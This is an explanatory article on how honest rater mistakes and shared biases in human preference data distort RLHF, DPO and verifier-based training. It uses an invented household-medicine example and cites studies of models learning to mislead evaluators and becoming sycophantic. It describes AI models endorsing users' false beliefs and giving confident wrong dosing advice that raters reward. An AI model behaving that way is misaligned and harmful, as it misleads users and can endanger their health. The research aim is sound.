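# Honest mistakes in human feedback: how they damage AI training and how to find and correct them

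## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it to teach qualities that nobody can write as a rule for a computer to check, such as tact or usefulness. A person reads two answers to the same question and records which is better. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. Most of these people mean well, but they make mistakes, and training treats a mistaken choice the same as a sound one.

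A rater is anyone whose judgment of a model's output is used in training. Paid raters, often hired through an outside firm, compare answers. Users of a product press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or pick between two answers. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave and report what happened.

### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. They then collect human choices between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that became the template, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

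The training signal comes from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which one the rater preferred. Some interfaces also let raters mark how strongly they prefer it. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale but reduced each rating to "A" or "B" for training, so a rater who leaned slightly towards A and a rater who was certain of A left the same record. The label is also only comparative, so the rater picks one answer even if both are wrong.

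To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a number r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1.39 gives the higher-scoring answer an 80% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The formula can also be used to infer scores from choices. If 80% of raters choose A over B, the scores that best fit their choices differ by ln(0.8/0.2), which is 1.39. This calculation uses only the raters' choices, so the result is the same whether or not A was the better answer.

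The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For each pair, training computes the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and adjusts the model to lower it. When the chosen answer leads by 3, the loss is about 0.05; when it trails by 3, the loss is about 3.05. The pairs that the model gets most wrong therefore pull on it hardest, and a mislabelled pair that the model would otherwise have scored correctly is among them. Since the reward model must later score answers that no person has seen, it has to pick up general features of the text that go along with being chosen. If raters tend to choose confident answers, a confident tone earns reward.

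In the last step the model under training goes by the name of policy. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to run freely, this process can end in text that scores well and reads as nonsense, with endless repetition or sudden changes of language. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

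maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. A high β keeps the policy close to the starting model, but the penalty is the same for a shift towards truer answers as for an equally large shift towards more persuasive ones.

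Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, pursues the same penalised objective without a reward model. Its inventors showed that the best policy for that objective implies a score for every answer. The score is β times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt and so cancels out. Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can compute directly from the preference pairs. DPO is simpler and takes less compute than reinforcement learning but, according to Lambert, performs slightly worse in most comparisons. It doesn't protect against bad labels, because it uses the same labels in the same formula.

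Such labels now come from AI judges as well as humans, including in many public preference datasets. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more and that of an AI-generated one at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. That comparison may be right, but the bias in human data still matters. The same book lists several biases that human choices pass on to models, including a preference for long answers and sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what the user believes or wants to hear even when it is wrong. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 took sycophancy to an extreme.

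### What the developer wants and what people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is what the developer wants, such as a correct program, and checking for it may take several experts with no time limit. The second is what people approve in practice, usually working alone and in a hurry. The third is the reward model's prediction of what those people would approve, and the policy trains only on this prediction.

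The programming task in Wen and colleagues' study shows how far human approval can differ from correctness. A program counted as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. The human judges, students with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was right. In a pilot, they checked programs mostly by writing simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests instead. Passing those tests predicted the judges' verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49, and almost as well as one judge's verdicts predicted another's (0.63). After further training on such rewards, people judged the programs even less accurately.

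More labels and a larger reward model can improve predictions of what raters will approve, but they don't bring that approval any closer to what the developer wants. A reward model that predicted approval perfectly would also reproduce the raters' mistakes. The natural standard for identifying those mistakes is the true label, meaning the label that careful, informed and unhurried judges would give, where such a label exists.

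### Honest mistakes and other bad labels

Careless raters do not really read what they are rating. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowdworkers, with screening, several pilots and a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% of the workers passed the check, which was meant to be simple and visible.

Saboteurs deliberately give false labels, for money, for amusement or to damage the model. In practice, sabotage is hard to distinguish from shirking. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes the Community Alignment dataset, required a written reason for 28% of the dataset's preference labels and had auditors grade the reasons. It removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks, and it classed reasons that were pasted in or seemed to be written by an AI tool as "adversarial behavior". Some of that may be sabotage,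 but much of it looks like people trying to finish the work faster.

Some labels look wrong to one person and right to another, though neither has made an error. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) describes a study in which annotators re-examined existing preference pairs and researchers sorted the doubtful ones by cause. Some of the original labels were plain mistakes. In other cases, the annotators disagreed about whether a casual tone was a fault, how harmful an answer was, or which of two different kinds of flaw was worse. If the choice between two answers depends entirely on taste, there is no correct label, so neither choice can be a mistake.

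An honest mistake is what remains: the rater reads both answers, tries to choose well, and picks the one that a careful judge would reject. Review does not reliably remove such errors. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes a recheck of 100 labels recording what certain research papers contained, all of which had already passed human quality assurance. The recheck found 26% of them wrong, mostly because people had overlooked fine details. (It relied on the output of an AI model, so the exact share deserves some caution.)

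*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much each annotator's judgments varied across items on one theme and compares this with random answering. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but their consistency varied along a continuous range. No separate group of bad annotators stood out, so the errors can't be attributed to just a few people.

The relationship between different raters' mistakes matters most for training. Random errors, such as a lapse of attention or a misread dose, are independent from rater to rater and have no common direction. Shared bias is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction on the same kind of item. Raters who have never met can share a bias, for example if they all find a brisk answer more trustworthy than a hedged one. The flip rate measures both kinds of mistake as the probability that a recorded label is the opposite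 of the true one.

### Why sincere raters pass the checks

Quality control mostly looks for inattention and disagreement. An attention check is an item with a hidden instruction, such as "choose the second option here", that anyone who reads it can follow. It is imprecise even as a test of reading. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) points out that inattentive people sometimes pass by luck and attentive people sometimes fail by misreading, and that the results of four such checks in one survey correlated only modestly. A sincere rater with a mistaken belief about medicine will normally pass, because the check doesn't test medical knowledge.

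Agreement between raters is the other common safeguard. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), annotation projects usually focus on getting it as high as possible. The raw percentage misleads, because two people who tossed coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two independent raters are each right 80% of the time on two-way choices where the right answer is A as often as B. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36.

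How evenly annotators split their judgments between two labels affects how much their agreement shows. *PairPref* (2026) reports a check in which one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0 because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether either could spot a bad item.

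Kappa does catch some raters whom attention checks miss. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) studied hate speech in German TikTok comments. One annotator passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. Kappa exposed this person because the others judged differently, so it would not expose someone who shared the majority's error. If the two raters in the calculation above were each *wrong* 80% of the time, they would still agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of items, with the same kappa of 0.36. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) says that high agreement suggests clear guidelines and reproducible results, but this example shows that those results can still be wrong.

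Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, offer a related hypothesis about working conditions. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and regular exposure to distressing material might all drift towards the same kind of answer, and a check based on agreement would not remove the drift. They have not measured this effect, but averaging does not remove a shared bias, even if every rater judges independently.

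Annotators often agree much less in real preference data than one might hope. MultiPref is a public collection of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that the two experts on an item disagree 50.1% of the time. They used a five-point scale, which gives people more ways to differ than a simple choice between two responses. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) allowed only three verdicts (better, same or worse). Trained in-house annotators and outside annotators gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter or so, one group saw a difference where the other saw a tie. Low agreement can therefore reflect close calls as well as mistakes.

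### An invented example: questions about household medicines

In this invented example, a company is building an assistant to answer questions about household medicines. It collects 10,000 preference pairs, each made up of an answer A and an answer B, and has five raters judge each pair, which produces 50,000 labels. The true label for a pair is the one a pharmacist with time to look things up would give, and it is A as often as B. The raters are sincere and never confer.

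In 8,000 ordinary pairs, each rater is right 80% of the time. In the other 2,000, the wrong answer is confident and the right one is cautious. For example, a user might ask whether it is safe to take paracetamol tablets with a cold-and-flu powder. The wrong answer is a plain yes, with the explanation that a painkiller and a cold remedy do different jobs. The right answer is a warning that many such powders already contain paracetamol, so taking both can exceed the safe daily dose, along with advice to read the packet or ask a pharmacist. A rater who doesn't know this may mistake the warning for evasion. On these pairs, each rater is right only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

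| | Ordinary pairs | Confident wrong vs cautious right | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Each rater right | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| Flip rate | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| Wrong labels | 8,000 of 40,000 | 6,000 of 10,000 | 14,000 of 50,000 |
| Agreement of two raters | 68% | 52% | 64.8% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

A fifth of the pairs produce 43% of the wrong labels, and on those pairs the wrong labels favour confident answers over cautious ones. The company doesn't know the true labels and sees only the overall kappa of 0.30. Raters who had no shared bias and were right 77% of the time on every pair would produce the same kappa.

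## Which mistakes average out and which do not

Collecting more labels removes the effect of some mistakes and strengthens the effect of others. The outcome for each pair depends mainly on whether its flip rate is below or above 50%.

### A constant flip rate

In the simplest case, every label has the same chance e of being wrong, whatever the pair and whichever answer is better. Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. A rater's label can favour A for two reasons: a careful judge would choose A and so does the rater, or a careful judge would choose B and the rater makes a mistake. Adding the two gives

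observed preference = (1 − e) × true preference + e × (1 − true preference)

which simplifies to

observed preference = (1 − 2e) × true preference + e.

With e = 0.2, a true preference of 90% for answer A appears in the data as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 74%. Answer A still has the higher Bradley-Terry score, but its lead falls from ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, to ln(0.74/0.26), about 1.05, which is less than half what it should be.

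If each label is flipped with probability e, the observed preference stays on the same side of 50% as the true one as long as e is below 0.5. At 0.5 every pair looks like a tie, and above 0.5 every preference reverses. Errors below 0.5 still shrink the preferred response's lead, measured in log-odds, and they shrink large leads more than small ones. With e = 0.2, a true preference of 60% appears as 56%, which cuts the lead by about 40%. A preference that every careful judge shares appears as 80%, so no observed lead can exceed 1.39.

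Smaller leads make the policy learn less from the feedback. Halving every lead has the same effect as doubling β, the strength of the penalty on drift. Mistakes also make labels less informative. The signal shrinks to 1 − 2e of its original size while the labels stay as scattered as before, so the number of labels needed for a given precision grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². That means 2.8 times as many labels at e = 0.2 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4. These rates are realistic, since *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of wrong labels in preference data at 20 to 40%.

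In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) observed the same pattern in two real reward models trained on a public preference dataset with between 0 and 50% of the labels swapped at random. The average lead of the chosen answer halved at 16% swaps in the smaller model (86 million parameters) and at 33% in the larger one (2 billion). The formula gives 19% for a true preference of 90%. The share of pairs that the models ranked correctly fell far less, by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, so a developer who tracks only that share will miss most of the damage.

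### Flip rates that differ by direction and by item

Raters may make one kind of mistake more often than its opposite. Let f be the chance that a rater rejects a cautious answer that is truly better, and g the chance that a rater chooses a cautious answer that is truly worse. Then

observed preference for the cautious answer = (1 − f − g) × true preference + g.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for likes and clicks on single answers, but the algebra is the same for pairs. If f = 0.30, g = 0.05, and careful judges would prefer the cautious answer 60% of the time, raters choose it only 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 44% of the time, and the reward model learns the wrong order. In this example, 20% of the labels on the pair are wrong. If the flip rate were 20% in both directions, raters would choose the cautious answer 56% of the time, and the model would learn the right order.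 With these values of f and g, the order reverses when the true preference for the cautious answer is between 50% and 69%, but not when it is stronger.

The difference is clearest when two answers are truly tied. Random error leaves the expected split at 50%, whatever the error rate, but a shared bias shifts it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a shift from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits the shifted labels scores one answer 0.12 higher than the other, even though they are equally good, and more labels only reduce the uncertainty around that false lead.

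If f and g were known, a developer could solve the formula for the true preference. In practice they vary from item to item, and a developer generally cannot infer them from the labels alone. Suppose raters choose the cautious answer 40% of the time on a certain kind of pair. The cautious answer might always be better, with raters missing this 60% of the time, or the confident answer might always be better, with raters missing this 40% of the time. Both explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more labels would not help to choose between them.

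Several labels per item help up to a point. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) proved that three independent labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify flip rates that depend on the item. For two-way choices, three labels are needed because there are three unknowns, the true preference, f and g. One label per item gives one measurable quantity, the share of labels for each answer. A second label adds how often two raters agree, and a third adds how often all three do. *InstanT* (2023), which restates the theorem, also requires that the labels carry some information, which rules out labels chosen at random.

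Even with three labels, two mirror-image explanations fit equally well, like the two just described for the cautious answers. The usual way to choose between them is to assume that raters are right more often than wrong, but that assumption fails on the pairs where a shared bias does the most damage.

Other methods add an assumption about the items or use outside information. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar items have similar flip rates, because people tend to mislabel similar things in the same way. This lets a developer pool evidence across items, but if raters are wrong about a whole group of similar items, the pooled evidence is wrong too. Pan and colleagues instead use a small set of labels known to be correct, which can show which mirror image is the true one. Without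 such labels, mistakes of this kind are hard even to notice. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated mistakes that depended on features of the behaviour being judged in standard robot-control tasks, and found that existing noise-removal methods had difficulty detecting them.

### A majority vote among five raters

The company with the medicine assistant has five labels for each pair. An obvious way to use them is to keep the answer that at least three raters chose. If each rater is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

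p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

A majority vote among five raters is right when at least three of them are right. On ordinary pairs, each rater has an 80% chance of being right, so if their errors are independent, the majority has a 94.2% chance. On pairs where a confident wrong answer faces a cautious right one, each rater's chance is 40%, and the majority's is 31.7%. Voting amplifies whatever most raters tend to do, so it makes a label worse when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right.

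| Raters per pair | Ordinary pairs | Confident wrong vs cautious right | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.7% | 84.0% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15.4% | 83.0% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | about 2% | about 80% |

With five raters, overall accuracy rises from 72% to about 82%, but the remaining errors are concentrated in the confident-wrong pairs. The majority is wrong on about 463 ordinary pairs and 1,365 confident-wrong pairs, so the confident-wrong pairs now account for 75% of the wrong labels, up from 43% before the vote. Hiring more raters eventually lowers overall accuracy, because accuracy on ordinary pairs can barely rise further while accuracy on confident-wrong pairs keeps falling. With unlimited raters, the company would have correct labels on all 8,000 ordinary pairs and wrong labels on all 2,000 confident-wrong pairs.

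Unanimity gives little protection against this bias. All five raters choose the wrong answer on about 158 pairs, and about 156 of those are confident-wrong pairs. If a company trusted its unanimous labels most, the errors it trusted most would come almost entirely from the raters' shared bias.

### How correlated mistakes reduce the number of votes

Raters' mistakes are correlated when they tend to fall on the same items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) gives a standard formula, which dates from 1965, for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

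effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation).

If the correlation between raters' mistakes is 0, k raters count as k independent raters, but if it is 1, they count as only one. In the medicine example, the raters never confer, yet their mistakes have a correlation of about 0.13 across the whole dataset, because some of the pairs they compare mislead most of them. Five raters therefore count as about 3.3 independent ones, and adding more raters could never raise that number above about eight.

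Shared errors can leave a panel of AI judges with far fewer effective votes than members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which leaves 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten judges had 3.51 effective votes, and even a 10–0 verdict carried no more evidence than 3.51 independent votes. Varying the model family or the wording of the prompt did not remove the shared errors. The figures for human raters may be higher or lower, but the same formula applies.

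The effective number of votes measures only how precise an average is. On the confident-wrong pairs alone, the five raters in the example make independent mistakes, so the effective number of votes is five. Their majority is still wrong on 68% of those pairs.

### Experiments that vary the amount of noise

Gao and colleagues raised the noise rate in steps from 5% to 50%. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, so they knew every true label and could control how many they corrupted. They then trained a smaller language model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts and to answer in dialogues, and measured how often its answers beat those of the starting model. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though training still helped slightly at 45% noise.

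They also compared three types of noise, found similar harm at equal rates, and concluded that the rate matters and the type does not. But none of the three consistently favoured one kind of answer, such as longer or more confident ones. The first flipped labels at random. The second made mistakes more likely when the two answers were close in quality. The third added a random amount to each answer's score, drawn from the same bell curve for both, so on average it favoured neither. With all three, as long as the overall error rate was below 50%, the better answer of every pair was still more likely to be chosen. The experiment therefore could not have detected the effect of a shared bias.

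Wu's experiment crossed that line, and the type of noise mattered a lot. Wu swapped every label among the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, rather than a random 30% of labels. This nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Mistakes on close pairs are also the hardest to repair. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concludes from simulations that no method can undo swapped labels on close pairs, even though its own method finds nearly all the swapped labels on clear-cut pairs.

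*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a result that explains why training can work despite so much random noise. It considers two kinds of prompts, each with its own correct answer, whose internal representations in the model form two clusters. If the clusters are compact and far apart, and the flip rate e is below one half by some margin, models trained with DPO or related methods make almost no errors on new prompts. The required margin shrinks as the dataset grows. If the clusters are less compact, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as before, ignoring logarithmic terms.

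Im and Li tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. In one dataset, about willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between parties that cannot communicate), the model's representations of the two sides were far apart. In the other, about a desire to remove safety precautions, they were closer together. The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates on the first dataset than on the second.

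Im and Li expect the theorem to hold with the average flip rate when rates vary between items. That is plausible if the variation is unrelated to anything the model can recognise. In the medicine example, the average flip rate is 28%, well below half, but the rate is 60% on pairs marked by a confident tone. A model that can recognise the tone can learn the wrong answer on those pairs while learning the correct one on ordinary pairs.

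### Why wrong answer keys do more harm

The most striking disagreement is over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the model's answer with an answer key or runs tests on the model's code. The check can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. If these errors are random, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) shows that they multiply the signal by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 1 − 2e again when the rates are equal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends, as long as this factor is positive. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies broadly supports this, although random errors also lower final accuracy when training time is limited or a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

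In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short Python problems. For each problem, they inverted the rewards for all the model's attempts with a fixed probability. Inverting the rewards for up to 20% of problems lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, and inverting them for 30% lowered it by about two. These losses were smaller than the margin of error. At 20%, the plausible range was from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance fell substantially when the rewards for 40% or more of problems were inverted.

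Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion. They re-examined a set of maths problems whose answer keys earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong, and found that at least 16% of the keys were correct. They removed those problems and trained a model on the rest. It scored 8 to 10% below a model trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

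Zhu and Kang then tested the effect of real human errors. They found mistakes in 372 of 600 items (62%) from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries that answer them. Across five models, training on the original items gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones. The error rate in these items is far above the usual estimates for preference data, so the losses in RLHF may not be as large.

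The two teams studied different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues randomly chose which rewards to flip each time a problem came up, so a problem with flipped rewards on one pass would usually have correct ones on the next, and the errors averaged out. They note that their controlled experiments did not cover lasting blind spots. A wrong answer key, by contrast, rewards the same wrong answer on every pass. In Zhu and Kang's maths data, the wrong keys were also mistakes that the model had made before training, so it could easily produce them again. The model earned rewards 149% higher than on correct keys but learned less. Gupta and Joshi explain the conflicting results the same way, noting that the optimistic ones concern random flips and the pessimistic ones concern errors tied to particular questions.

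Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker whose errors they controlled. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. When the checker instead accepted wrong answers within a fixed distance of the right one, on either side, accuracy stopped improving well short of its normal level. When it accepted such answers on only one side, either always too high or always too low, the resulting model was even worse, although this checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training than the two-sided one.

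## How training enlarges a bias that raters share

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training enlarges a bias that raters share, and by how much. The paper defines sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user's message conveys. But most of its results hold for any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not, including the confident wrong answers in the medicine example.

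### How the reward reshapes the starting policy

RLHF maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For any one prompt, the policy that does this best has a simple form:

trained probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(reward / β) over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. It helps to call 1/β the optimisation pressure, because a weaker penalty lets the reward push harder. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the pressure itself, so a β of 5 in their notation is a penalty strength of 0.2 here.)

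In this idealised form, training invents nothing. It takes the answers that the starting policy would already give and makes the high-scoring ones more common. A behaviour therefore spreads exactly when, among those answers, it is positively correlated with the weight exp(pressure × reward). If a share p of the answers show the behaviour, that share changes by

p(1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀) / Z

where W₁ is the average weight of the answers that show it and W₀ the average weight of those that don't. Under weak pressure the weight is close to 1 + pressure × reward, and the change is roughly

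pressure × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it).

So for weak optimisation, it is enough to compare two average rewards.

In the medicine example, raters choose the confident wrong answer over the cautious right one 60% of the time, which gives it a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Suppose the starting policy answers such questions confidently and wrongly 30% of the time, and that every confident wrong answer earns one reward and every cautious right answer earns another. (Real reward models score every answer differently, but this simplifies the calculation.) At a pressure of 5, the odds of a confident wrong answer grow by a factor of exp(5 × 0.405), or about 7.6. The odds rise from 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 to 3.25, so the share of confident wrong answers rises from 30% to about 76%.

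| Optimisation pressure (1/β) | Confident wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

Above a pressure of about 3, the policy gives the wrong answer more often than the raters chose it. Training on majority votes increases the error, because a majority of five raters picks the wrong answer on 68% of these pairs. This raises the wrong answer's lead to 0.77, and at a pressure of 5 the policy then gives the wrong answer 95% of the time.

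The company could easily miss this. On ordinary questions its raters are right 80% of the time, so the reward favours the right answer by 1.39. If the starting policy is also wrong on 30% of those questions, the same training cuts that error rate to 0.04%. If one question in five is misleading, the overall error rate halves, from 30% to about 15%, but nearly all the remaining errors are confident wrong answers about medicines.

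When rewards vary among agreeing answers or among correcting ones, whether training increases agreement can depend on the optimisation pressure. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample, illustrated here with simple numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, so weak optimisation makes them more common. Above a pressure of about 0.93, the rare high-scoring corrections make agreeing answers less common than they were before training. If instead a few agreeing answers score extremely well, weak optimisation can reduce agreement and strong optimisation can increase it. A developer who checks only the average rewards would miss both effects.

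### Policies that already know the answer

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting policy gives each answer half the time, and is close to zero when it nearly always gives the same one. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, hardly shifts. Knowledge protects a model much better from moderate pressure than from strong pressure. In the medicine example, at a pressure of 5, a policy that starts with 1% confident wrong answers ends with 7%, and one that starts at 0.1% ends below 1%. But the odds grow 7.6-fold in both cases, and at a pressure of 10 the 1% becomes 37%.

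The share p also depends on the prompt, including what the user has said in it. A model can be sure of an answer when someone simply asks the question and much less sure after the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 13 open models with multiple-choice questions. Models rarely gave up the answers they were most sure of when the user's wrong guess came with the question. But when the guess came as a reply to the model's answer, most of the fully trained models abandoned answers they were sure of nearly as often as answers they were less sure of. So a developer who wants to know whether p is safely small has to measure it on conversations in which users push back.

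### From the raters' choices to the reward gap

The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers comes from mixed pairs, in which raters compare one of each. Only these pairs show which kind of answer raters prefer. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds of the raters' preference, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that a rater picks the agreeing answer. They then average the log-odds over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the gap in average reward.

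Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons without creating a gap in its favour, because a lopsided loss shifts the average log-odds far more than a narrow win does. Suppose nine in ten of the confident wrong answers beat the cautious one 60% of the time, and the tenth, which tells the user to double the dose, wins 1% of the time. Raters choose the wrong answer in 54% of all comparisons, but the average tilt is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.09, so the cautious answer's reward is higher than the average reward of the wrong answers.

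This loophole is real but small. It depends on average rewards, which determine whether confident wrong answers become more or less common only when optimisation is weak. In the example just given, these answers start to spread once the pressure passes about 0.1. At a pressure of 5, they rise from 30% to about 75%, because the double-dose advice disappears and more plausible wrong answers replace it. The fact that raters reject the worst cases should therefore give developers little reassurance.

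Real preferences never fit Bradley-Terry exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap still favours agreement as long as the tilt is larger than ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs, and every preference probability, true or predicted, lies between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and a tilt of 0.405, the guarantee holds only if predicted preferences are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average, which is a demanding standard. They also construct an example with four possible answers where the tilt is positive (0.316) but the fitted reward gap is negative (−0.066).

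### Best-of-N selection and the tests

Developers can also use a reward model without further training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. A larger N means more pressure. Shapira and colleagues show that this also reweights the starting policy, but by a power of each answer's rank instead of an exponential of its score. An answer that scores higher than a fraction U of the starting policy's answers gets the weight N × U^(N−1).

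Best-of-N picks the attempt with the highest reward, however small its lead. If rewards are equal within each group, the policy in the medicine example gives a confident wrong answer whenever at least one of its N attempts is confident and wrong. The probability of this is 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% at N = 4. If raters had preferred confident wrong answers only 51% of the time, reinforcement learning at a pressure of 5 would have raised the share of those answers to just 34%, but best-of-four would still have raised it to 76%.

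In the first of two tests, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. A language model wrote 128 answers to each question, 64 under a system instruction to support the user and 64 under one to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score, and the largest reward model did no better than the smallest. The two instructions may also have produced different styles, so part of the gap could come from reward models scoring an encouraging tone higher. One of the example prompts asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, where agreeing is hardly an error.

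*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a stricter test of five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. The test kept only the questions that each model got right when the user suggested no answer. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the models preferred it on 24 to 63% of those questions.

For the other test, Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by the direction of their reward gap and applied best-of-N selection to a separate policy. Larger N made sycophantic answers more common on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and rarer where it favoured correction. The same policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. These results are good evidence that the reward gap affects behaviour. The earlier step, from the raters' bias to the reward gap, still depends on the theorem, because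 nobody in the experiment measured the raters behind these reward models.

### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Raters may favour agreement out of kindness to the user, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. The second reason should matter most when the rater and the user are the same person. Someone who asks whether a cold-and-flu powder is safe to take with paracetamol may already believe it is, and so find a warning less convincing than an independent rater would. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training makes a model more sycophantic when users rate the answers to their own prompts than when independent raters do.

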